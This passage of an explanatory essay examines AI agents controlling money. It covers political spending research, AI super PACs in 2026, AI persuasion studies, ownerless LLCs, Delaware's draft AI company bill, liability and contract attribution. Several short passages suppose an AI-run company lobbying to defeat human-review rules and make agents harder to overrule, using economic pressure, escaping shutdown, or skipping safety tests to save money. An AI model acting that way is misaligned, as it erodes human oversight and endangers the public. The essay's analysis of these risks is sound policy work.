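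More hours of work also help less when something else is scarce. A million hours of lamp design would do little for Nora if her supplier could make only 10,000 lamps a year. Laine's conclusion seems to follow if AI can do nearly everything, including running the factory and checking the results. The agents that have run real shops so far are not close to that, so his argument applies to a possible future rather than to what $10 million can do today.

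### Does money buy political influence?

American companies spend far less on political donations than we would expect if donations reliably bought favourable laws. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) returned to it with figures from the 2000 elections. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence firms and their staff gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Four in ten of the 500 largest US companies didn't have a political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects donations from people such as a company's managers and passes them on to candidates. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, although the law allowed $10,000.

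Some donors appear to have got very large returns on their political donations, but such returns were probably uncommon. If they were common, other industries would have rushed to give more, and most did not. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $3,000 from the sugar industry was almost certain to win a representative's vote for sugar subsidies in 1985. The subsidy won by 267 votes to 146, but by that estimate it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's money. The 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000, for a policy worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

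Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that donations buy many votes. They reviewed nearly 40 articles and found that, in three out of four instances, contributions had either no statistically significant effect on how legislators voted or the opposite of the expected effect. They also analysed House votes from 1978 to 1994 on bills that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a representative's support for the Chamber by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing the representative with one from the other party changed it by more than 30 points. When the researchers compared each representative's votes over time, the effect of money disappeared.

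"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" suggests that most political giving resembles giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in 2000, which is too little to buy a favour but enough to feel involved. The paper is good evidence that donations rarely change recorded votes, but weaker evidence about the rest of politics, since legislators also decide which bills reach a vote and what the small print contains. Its data also come from before 2010, when the courts removed limits on important kinds of political spending.

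A donation might also buy access to officials. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, helped them by emailing 191 congressional offices to request a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The prospective attendees were all local CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns. Emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them donors, and the rest called them constituents.

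The representative or the chief of staff, the most senior aide, met 12.5% of the groups that CREDO had described as donors and 2.4% of those it had described as constituents. Including other senior staff, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Donors met more senior people, but they didn't get more meetings overall, since 51.6% of them met somebody from the office, compared with 56.7% of constituents.

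Because the experiment randomized which offices learned about the donations, the word "donors" very probably caused the difference. The size of the difference is less certain, because the percentages represent about eight meetings out of 64 and three out of 127. All the offices belonged to one party. The experiment also provides little evidence about policy, since only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. An AI agent could easily send the same email for a company that had donated, although a congressional office might hesitate to meet a company that has no people to send.

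In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared surveys of public opinion on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported and about 45% of those that four in five supported. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's views made almost no difference.

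Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. "Rich" here means people near the top tenth of incomes, so the data cannot show how much influence billionaires have. Neither study measured spending. Rich people may have more influence because they vote more often or know more politicians, and an AI agent with a large bank balance would have neither advantage.

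### AI money in the 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an unusually direct test of money's political power, because groups with AI money spent heavily to shape AI law. They worked mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, whose funders include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million by its own count in support of stricter regulation. Ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Of its 48 candidates, 41 won and two were in races still too close to call.

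The second record is less impressive than it looks because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Money did not guarantee victory in the races where AI super PACs spent most. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan after Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. In heavily Republican South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who also lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes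 her race as the groups' largest bet of the general election. Neither case proves that the money had no effect, since nobody knows how many votes the candidates would have won without it.

The money may also have had aims that election results don't measure. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, partly because it thought it could shape candidates' positions on AI during them. A state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill. Kalla and Broockman make a similar point about political money in general, comparing researchers who study only donations to police who count only the guns that robbers fire. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October and plans to spend again in 2028. Nobody seems to have measured whether its spending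 has discouraged any legislation.

The donors' unpopularity with voters worked against them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that backing from AI super PACs made them less inclined to support a candidate, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

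The sums were also small by American standards. Together, the two networks spent about $117 million, less than 1% of the more than $16 billion raised in the election cycle. Elon Musk alone spent over $445 million. Since the networks wanted opposite laws, some of their spending probably cancelled out.

### How AI could make persuasion cheaper

Much political money pays for persuasion, such as advertisements, text messages and door-to-door canvassing. AI can now do some of this work better than professionals. A 2026 preprint from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years.

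Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

The difference in cost may matter even more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and a typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so each one cost about £23 in wages, not counting time between conversations. The preprint does not give the cost of Claude's conversations, but a few pages of text from an AI model cost far less than £23. On the same budget, a campaign could probably pay for many times as many conversations with AI as with human canvassers.

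The researchers' other experiments suggest why AI persuades so well. In debates about British policy, AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while elite human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of factual claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Computing power therefore seems to make AI more persuasive by letting it make more claims, whether or not they are true.

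The effects fade, however. A conversation with AI moved people's political attitudes by 12.9 points out of 100 immediately afterwards, but only 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas most voters won't spend a quarter of an hour texting a campaign. An organisation would have to reach people repeatedly to keep its influence, and companies that run messaging services could block it.

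Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns might buy better systems than their rivals. Even if every campaign had equal access, the companies that build the systems might gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one. The outcome depends partly on prices, because many small organisations could not afford human canvassers but may be able to afford a chatbot.

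### What could a company run by an AI agent spend on politics?

Congress wrote US election law with human managers in mind, so a company managed by an AI agent would presumably fall under the ordinary rules for companies. It could not give its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. It could set up a PAC, but individuals would have to fund it. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that corporate PACs get almost all their money from managers. A company with no human managers would have to ask its shareholders for donations instead.

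Independent spending is much less restricted. The US Supreme Court decided in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that the government cannot limit what companies spend on political messages, such as advertisements for or against a candidate, if they don't coordinate with a campaign. A federal appeals court then allowed unlimited donations to groups that only spend independently, which led to super PACs. An AI-managed company with $10 million could therefore probably give all of it to a super PAC. It could also hire human lobbyists.

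No court seems to have decided whether a company's message counts as protected speech when an AI agent chose it. The *Citizens United* majority described companies as associations of citizens, which fits poorly if no citizen chose the message. But the majority also argued that the public has a right to hear speech whatever its source, and that argument would apply equally to an AI-managed company. A state that created such companies could try to ban them from spending on elections, though a court might strike down the ban.

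The rules on foreign spending leave another gap. Foreign citizens may not spend money on US elections or take part in a company's decisions about such spending. An AI agent has no citizenship, but if a foreigner told an American company's agent to fund a super PAC, the ban should still apply. Investigators would need to find the instruction, though, and political money is already hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

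In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari points out that US law treats companies as legal persons with a right to free speech, which covers political spending. He warns that an incorporated AI could use the same right to lobby and fund politicians who would protect and expand the rights of AIs.

When an oil company lobbies for a tax break, people make the decision and receive the profit. A company whose agent nobody could overrule might instead lobby for laws that made agents even harder to overrule, and each success would make the next one easier. An agent instructed to maximise profit might do this without caring about AI rights. For example, if a new law would require a human to review every large payment, at a cost of $2 million a year, the agent might conclude that spending $1 million to defeat the law was a good investment.

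Harari's warning is more convincing about what the law may permit than about what the money would achieve. An AI-run company would first need a surplus, and Andon Market has only lost money. Its political spending would face the same difficulties as anyone else's, and voters who dislike donations from the human executives of AI companies are unlikely to welcome them from an AI. Quietly asking for changes to obscure regulations could work better, because few voters would notice.

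### What if people refuse the money?

A bank balance is useful only if the bank carries out the owner's instructions, sellers accept payment and courts protect the owner's property. A government can tax the money, freeze the account or take the assets by force. On this view, wealth depends on society's continued consent, and an AI system that used its wealth against people would soon lose it.

Banks and police can stop an openly hostile agent, which is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could take over a country simply by getting rich. A bank can block the agent's payments. Even an agent with a self-custody wallet needs a data centre that will accept its money, and the police can go there and shut the agent down. Lasting control would require more than money, such as weapons or a population that could not manage without the agent's services.

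The objection is much weaker when people gain the power. If Nora owned a thousand profitable companies run by obedient agents, the law would protect her money as it protects any other fortune. Whether owners like her could keep their capital after most people had lost their wages would depend on politics as well as property law.

An agent that controlled money without breaking the law might also keep people's cooperation. Bales points out that force is risky for an AI system because people would fight back, perhaps with other AI systems on their side. Trade could be safer, since people who earn money from the system have a reason to leave it alone. Bales adds that paying people for work may not count as dominating them if they benefit. But economic pressure can still be a form of power. If an AI-run company paid half the wages in a town, the mayor would find it hard to oppose the company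 even if it never threatened anyone.

Companies would also have to coordinate to stop an agent by refusing its money. If 99 data centre companies turned the agent away and one accepted its payments, the agent could keep running. Each company would have a reason to accept, because it would earn the whole fee while everyone shared the risk. Only a rule that binds all of them would solve this problem, so influence over the rules would be especially valuable to the agent.

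A court may also freeze an agent's account too late to stop its money from affecting an election. If an agent had paid for the $8 million campaign against Bores in June and a court had frozen its account in July, Bores would still have lost.

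## Can a company legally exist with no human in charge?

An AI agent can already make a company's daily decisions if a human or another company owns the business. It is much less clear whether a company can exist with no human owner or manager. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US law already allows this, but no court seems to have tested the idea. Delaware's narrower draft bill would let an AI agent manage a company, but the company would dissolve if it lost its owner.

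### Bayern's company without members

Bayern's argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US company. An LLC's owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. State law fills the gaps and makes a few rules compulsory. To free her lamp business's agent from any owner by Bayern's route, Nora would take four steps.

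1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that obliges the LLC to do whatever the agent decides.
3. She transfers the business's money and contracts to the LLC.
4. She withdraws as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The LLC would still be a legal person, so it could own the $50,000, sign contracts and sue. The agent itself would own nothing, but it would decide how the LLC used its property, and nobody would have a legal right to overrule it or collect the profits. If Bayern is right, software can get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any legislature making it a legal person.

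The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that the Act lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and that this rule is not on the list. Nora could therefore write an agreement that lets the LLC continue indefinitely without members. As a fallback, she could form two LLCs and make each the only member of the other, so that both would always have a member although no human would own either.

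A court might refuse to accept either version. Legislators who let owners write their own rules presumably assumed that there would be owners, and an operating agreement is an odd contract once its only human party has left. *Semi-Annual Review of Key Delaware Corporate & Commercial Decisions* (Pileggi, Brennecke and Abner, 2026) describes a recent ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. The court reiterated that the dissolution of an LLC ultimately depends on the authority of the state that chartered it, not purely on contract. The case involved a deadlocked company, not AI, but the same principle would help a judge who wanted to dissolve Nora's LLC.

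However, somebody would first have to bring the case. Nobody has much reason to sue an LLC that pays its suppliers and taxes, so it could trade for years before a creditor or state official challenged it. The risk of dissolution would probably matter most after the company had caused harm.

Other lawyers share Bayern's view that the law leaves a gap. John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that several states have no clear rule against a company run entirely by an AI agent. He and Delaware's Secretary of State repeat the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But a bank or a large supplier may want more certainty than the lack of a clear ban provides.

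In Ohio, an AI agent called Manfred reportedly registered a company named Aineko LLC. The claim comes from the business that sells the service, so it deserves some caution. Even a genuine registration would show little about who controls the company, because the person or agent filing Ohio's form for a new LLC gives the company's name, a contact for legal papers and an authorised representative's signature, but does not have to list the members.

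### Why wrongdoers might want one

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies controlled only by software would prosper first and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because they would have the greatest advantage over human-run companies there. The police can arrest a human manager or persuade him to testify against his partners, but they can't do either with software. An honest business, such as a lamp shop, gains much less from having no human in charge, and it may lose customers who want a person to complain to.

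LoPucki's argument is weaker for criminals who want to get rich. A company with no members has no lawful way to pay its founder, and secret payments would leave a trail that investigators could follow. Criminals can also already hide quite well behind ordinary shell companies with false owners. A company without members would be more useful to someone who wants to fund an attack and doesn't expect the money back.

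He also doubts that any one government could keep such companies out. Founders can register a company in one jurisdiction and do business in another, and they can move the registration if the rules change. Governments compete for registration fees. US states know little about who controls the companies they register, so they may not be able to tell which have no human controller. If he is right, a single permissive jurisdiction could undermine stricter laws everywhere else.

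### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several US states have passed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. These laws would prevent an agent from owning Nora's $50,000 in its own name. They would not clearly stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person there is the LLC, not the software.

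An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, is more thorough. It would deny AI systems personhood and property, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. It would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, even if the company has a human owner. That ban would be hard to enforce against a company whose human manager approved everything an agent proposed.

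Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that once AI attains self-awareness and agency, the law could make it a legal person that serves as a director or manager like anyone else. Delaware's proposal, by contrast, does not depend on whether AI is self-aware, because the new company would be the legal person.

### What the Delaware draft would allow

The draft bill is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm commentary published on 30 November, describes the bill as awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

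The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business entity, and the member would appoint an AI agent as manager. The agent would run the business, but the member could change the agent's abilities and training, rewrite the company's purpose, inspect its records or close it at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

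The AIC would dissolve if it lost its member, and the operating agreement could not override this rule, so Nora could not take Bayern's fourth step. But the draft does not guarantee that a human ultimately owns the AIC, because an LLC may own one, although another AIC may not. If a court accepted Bayern's argument, an LLC without members could own an AIC, and no human would own either company. Every applicant must still name an individual whom the state can contact, but this person might have no power over the agent.

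At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each test within it could last up to 24. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would choose the participants. Only a business entity could apply, so Nora would have to apply through her lamp company. Applicants could request exemptions from Delaware's regulations, but not from its criminal or consumer protection laws.

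An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", though he doubted that any company would try it. But during the trial, an AIC may test its product only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, excluding individuals. It apparently could not sell to shoppers, so Andon Market, the gift shop that the agent Luna runs in San Francisco, would not qualify in its present form.

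The member would have to provide enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The draft gives no figure. The AIC would also have to be able to pay its debts as they fall due, have assets that exceed its liabilities plus the minimum, and have enough capital for its type of business. A company that meets all these conditions is "adequately capitalized".

Fraud and many other legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove when software makes the decision. The draft addresses this by having courts presume that an agent knew any fact it possessed or could derive from its training. For a language model trained on much of the public internet, that might include almost every published safety warning. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Fasken notes that it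 is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

The presumptions would make it easier to win a case against the AIC. They would not put any more money in its account.

### A company with $250,000 causes a $4 million loss

Suppose Nora's lamp company forms an AIC to supply hotels and gives it $250,000 in cash. The Secretary of State has set the minimum at $100,000, and the AIC has no debts. Its agent approves a lamp with faulty wiring, a hotel burns down, and a court orders the AIC to pay $4 million to the hotel and its injured guests.

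If only the AIC has to pay, the victims recover $250,000 of the $4 million they lost, or about 6 cents per dollar. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might order.

The victims would therefore want to make Nora's lamp company pay, since it is the AIC's member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, the draft protects the member from the AIC's debts, including claims that the AIC was merely the member's tool or agent. With $250,000 in cash and no debts, the AIC passed the numerical tests before the fire. But the victims could argue that $250,000 was never enough capital for a business that wires lamps in hotels. If a judge agreed, the victims would still have to prove under ordinary law that the AIC was the member's tool or agent.

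Nora's company would also be liable if it had used the AIC for fraud or for a violation of the law that it should have recognised, or if it had let the AIC operate outside its stated purpose when it should have known better. The company would remain responsible for its own conduct too. For example, victims might sue it for negligence if it had kept using the agent after learning that the agent approved dangerous wiring.

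Another part of the draft could undo much of this protection. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce that duty. After the judgment, the AIC would need more than $4.1 million in assets to cover the $4 million it owes plus the $100,000 minimum. Nora's company would then have to add over $3.85 million, and the victims could recover everything.

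Nora's lawyers would reply that the draft protects members from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". They could also dissolve the AIC, after which a member's liability for the remaining claims cannot exceed what it received from the company's leftover assets. The victims would answer that the duty to add capital arose before the dissolution. The draft does not settle this dispute, and existing Delaware law offers only limited guidance. In one Delaware case, a lender sued a co-founder under a law that lets creditors enforce a member's obligation to contribute capital. But the co-founder owed a specific contribution, whereas the duty in the draft grows with the AIC's debts.

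Even if the victims won against the member, they might not collect $4 million, because the member is Nora's company, not Nora herself. If the company had $300,000 of its own, they would collect at most $550,000 unless they could also reach her personal assets. The draft requires each applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalized, but without a minimum figure it is hard to know how much that would help.

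This table shows what the victims would recover in each case, ignoring legal costs and taxes.

| Situation | Victims recover | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AIC pays | $250,000 | $3,750,000 |
| The AIC also has $1 million of insurance | $1,250,000 | $2,750,000 |
| The AIC also has $4 million of insurance | $4,000,000 | $0 |
| The member must pay too, but has only $300,000 | $550,000 | $3,450,000 |
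| The member must pay too, and can | $4,000,000 | $0 |

### What insurance would change

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. If the AIC has a 1% chance each year of causing a $4 million fire, the expected harm is $40,000 a year. But the AIC can lose at most its $250,000, so its own expected loss is only $2,500 a year.

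Suppose a safety test costing $10,000 a year would halve the risk. The test would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save the AIC only $1,250, so an agent instructed to maximise profit would skip it, even if the agent were neither malicious nor badly designed. State Representative Frank Burns made a similar objection, saying the liability protection would "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

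Full insurance could pay the victims and also correct the incentive. An insurer that expected to pay out $40,000 a year would charge at least that much. If it could verify the safety test, it could reduce the premium by up to $20,000, which would give the agent a reason to buy the test. The draft lets an AIC buy insurance but does not require it. Fasken reports that critics have asked whether Delaware should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

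Customers might insist on insurance even if the state did not. An article on Technical.ly argues that an AI running an LLC would have an incentive to obey the law and maintain its insurance, because most businesses demand minimum cover from one another. The hotel in the example could have refused to buy lamps from an uninsured AIC, but the hotel's guests had no contract with the AIC and so could not have required it to carry insurance.

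An insurer might also be hard to find. RSE Magazine's *Delaware* reports that by mid-2026, US insurers had 2,369 filings in force across 49 states that excluded risks from generative AI. The magazine does not show how many policies the filings affected, so the number is only a rough sign of insurers' reluctance. If insurance became compulsory while few companies sold it, most AICs could not open.

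### Does the new company create somebody to sue?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They think it would be worse for agents to trade from anonymous infrastructure abroad, where no court can reach them. An AIC would at least have a registered address, some cash and a log of its activities, and officials could suspend it. It would also have to tell customers that it was a temporary test company.

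This is a reasonable argument for regulating agents that would otherwise have no identifiable owner, but the people behind such agents may not apply. Someone who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes Delaware's Attorney General. The most likely applicants are existing companies, which victims can already sue.

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that existing tort law, which covers harm outside contracts, is flexible enough to deal with AI. She calls it a "legal fallacy" to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals. In her view, a person or company is already behind the agent, and courts can adjust the standard of care as they have for other technologies. The Delaware draft would make the AIC the agent's principal and protect the member from claims based on agency law. Victims could then sue the AIC, which would have $250,000,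 but they might lose their claim against a richer defendant.

Delaware officials do not entirely agree about the purpose of the protection. According to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, Patibanda-Sanchez said "We're not trying to shield liability" and described the aim as defining where liability lies. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the trial would be the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Both can be true, since the state may want information while applicants want protection, but the liability shield better explains why a business would volunteer.

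Critics disagree about whether the protection would be too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide the protection its designers intend. The duty to add capital is one good reason for doubt. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified.

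The usual justification for limited liability is that people would be reluctant to invest in a business they do not run if they could lose their homes when it failed. This reasoning partly applies to an AIC, since the member does not make the daily decisions. But the member chooses the agent, can alter its training and is the company's only owner, so the member has far more control than someone who owns a few shares in a carmaker.

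An ordinary LLC already protects its owners, and Delaware does not require them to put in a minimum amount of cash. Nora could already let an agent run her existing company without an application, a capital test or a time limit. An AIC would impose those conditions, but it would give her clearer rules about AI managers and stronger protection against claims that the AIC was merely her company's tool. It is unclear how many businesses would find this worthwhile. WHYY reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem".

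### Other ways to assign responsibility

Under a 2026 bill proposed by Argentina's government, a company run by AI would still need a human representative and a promoter, the person who sets the company up. The promoter would have unlimited liability, so in the hotel example they would owe the $3.75 million that the company could not pay. The amount victims recovered would still depend on the promoter's wealth, and a rich founder might pay somebody with few assets to take the role. A rival Argentine bill focuses instead on human responsibility for AI.

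Unlimited liability would give the promoter a strong reason to supervise the agent, but it would also discourage useful businesses whose founders could not afford to lose everything. Compulsory insurance might protect victims better and cost founders less, if insurers were willing to sell it.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, proposes the A-corp, a company that AI systems would run and humans would own. It is meant to solve the problem of identifying who caused a harm, which a victim has to do before anyone can settle who pays. This is difficult because AI systems are hard to tell apart. A company can run a thousand copies of the same model, give them different instructions, and delete or replace them within seconds. If one copy approved the faulty lamp, shutting down that copy would achieve little while the other 999 kept working.

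The three scholars divide the problem into two parts. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. "Thick" identity separates AI systems from one another, so that the law can treat each as a lasting unit with stable goals. They consider thick identity necessary because owners cannot perfectly control their agents, and penalizing only the owner may not change what the agent does.

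An A-corp would provide thin identity through its registered human owners, and thick identity less directly. The corporation would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need, and a court could seize both. The managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals, because a system with different goals might waste the money or attract a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a fairly coherent unit as a result, however many copies it contained. The victims of the fire could sue the corporation without working out which copy had approved the lamp.

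The second half of the proposal assumes that agents will protect their resources, and current agents often don't. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's vending machine experiment, gave away its entire stock when reporters asked for it. A more capable agent might guard its money more carefully, but that would also make it harder for its owners to control. The link to a human owner does not depend on this assumption, so it could be useful even with today's agents.

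A-corps would have the same problem as AICs when damages exceeded the company's assets. If a corporation with only $250,000 caused a $4 million fire, the victims could know exactly which corporation was responsible and still be unable to recover most of their losses from it.

### Competition between states

Delaware has a strong financial reason to attract new types of company. According to Spotlight Delaware, more than 2 million companies have their legal home there and pay over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Fasken says Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away with laws that favour managers.

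The trial would raise very little money. At $1,000 a year for each AIC, Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise $20 million, or about 1% of what it now collects from companies. The state would gain more by becoming the usual home for companies run by AI, if they become common. The investor Mark Cuban made that argument in April 2026, when he urged a state to let people form companies with AI agents, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!"

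This rivalry supports part of LoPucki's prediction. Delaware is considering AI-managed companies partly for the revenue, and its officials argue that the business will otherwise go elsewhere. But its draft does not allow the company without owners that LoPucki feared. It requires a member, capital and official approval, all of which make an AIC less convenient than an ordinary LLC. Delaware may face pressure to loosen these conditions later, if another state offers the same protection with fewer of them. It could then lower the minimum capital without a new law, because the Secretary of State sets the figure.

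States that reject AI personhood might not be able to keep AICs out. US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs and to its owners' liability for its debts. A Utah court could therefore respect an AIC's liability shield even though Utah does not recognise AI as a person. The court might refuse if it thought the AIC was a way around Utah's law. The Delaware text gives it some basis for refusing, because the text defines "person" to include an AI agent acting as manager.

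Private companies have also helped shape the proposal. Nay's company leads the partnership that is developing the rules for AICs. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the founder of the firm building the framework presented the plan with the official who would run it. Delaware paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. That is a small sum, but a firm that sells legal AI could gain much more from early influence over the rules.

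In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, sent a letter demanding Delaware's documents on the plan by 9 November. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he feared the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility and help hidden interests lock out competitors. Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the House, so Comer will presumably lose the chair in January.

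Burns, a Democrat, thinks concern about AI crosses party lines. He told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law could end Delaware's business of registering companies. National rules would stop states from competing to offer the weakest conditions, but a founder could still register the company in another country.

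## Who is bound when AI agents make contracts?

A person or company that uses an AI agent to make a contract is normally bound by it, even if nobody read the terms or expected the result. The main exception is for mistakes that the other side noticed or should have noticed. These rules work fairly well when people can step in and resolve a misunderstanding. They are harder to apply when software negotiates on both sides. In those negotiations, people with better software may also get better prices.

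### How the law connects a deal to a person

Two US statutes settled about 25 years ago that contracts made by software can be binding. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract only because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. Its drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders paper when stock runs low, but their definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover one that runs on a language model. The act leaves most errors by the program itself to the ordinary law of mistake.

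The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written more detailed rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 to cover AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce.

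Under UNCITRAL's (2025) text and guide, the parties can agree in advance on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. So if Nora's lamp company rents its agent from a software firm and the agent buys something, the buyer would normally be the lamp company, not the software firm. This holds even if the result is unexpected. The guide treats automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

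This rule works only if there is a person or company behind the agent. An LLC without members would count as such a company if a court accepted that it existed. But if an agent bought something with cryptocurrency from its own wallet, on nobody's behalf, the seller might have no one to sue.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The law firm Lerners notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled this out, but Moffatt did not open it.

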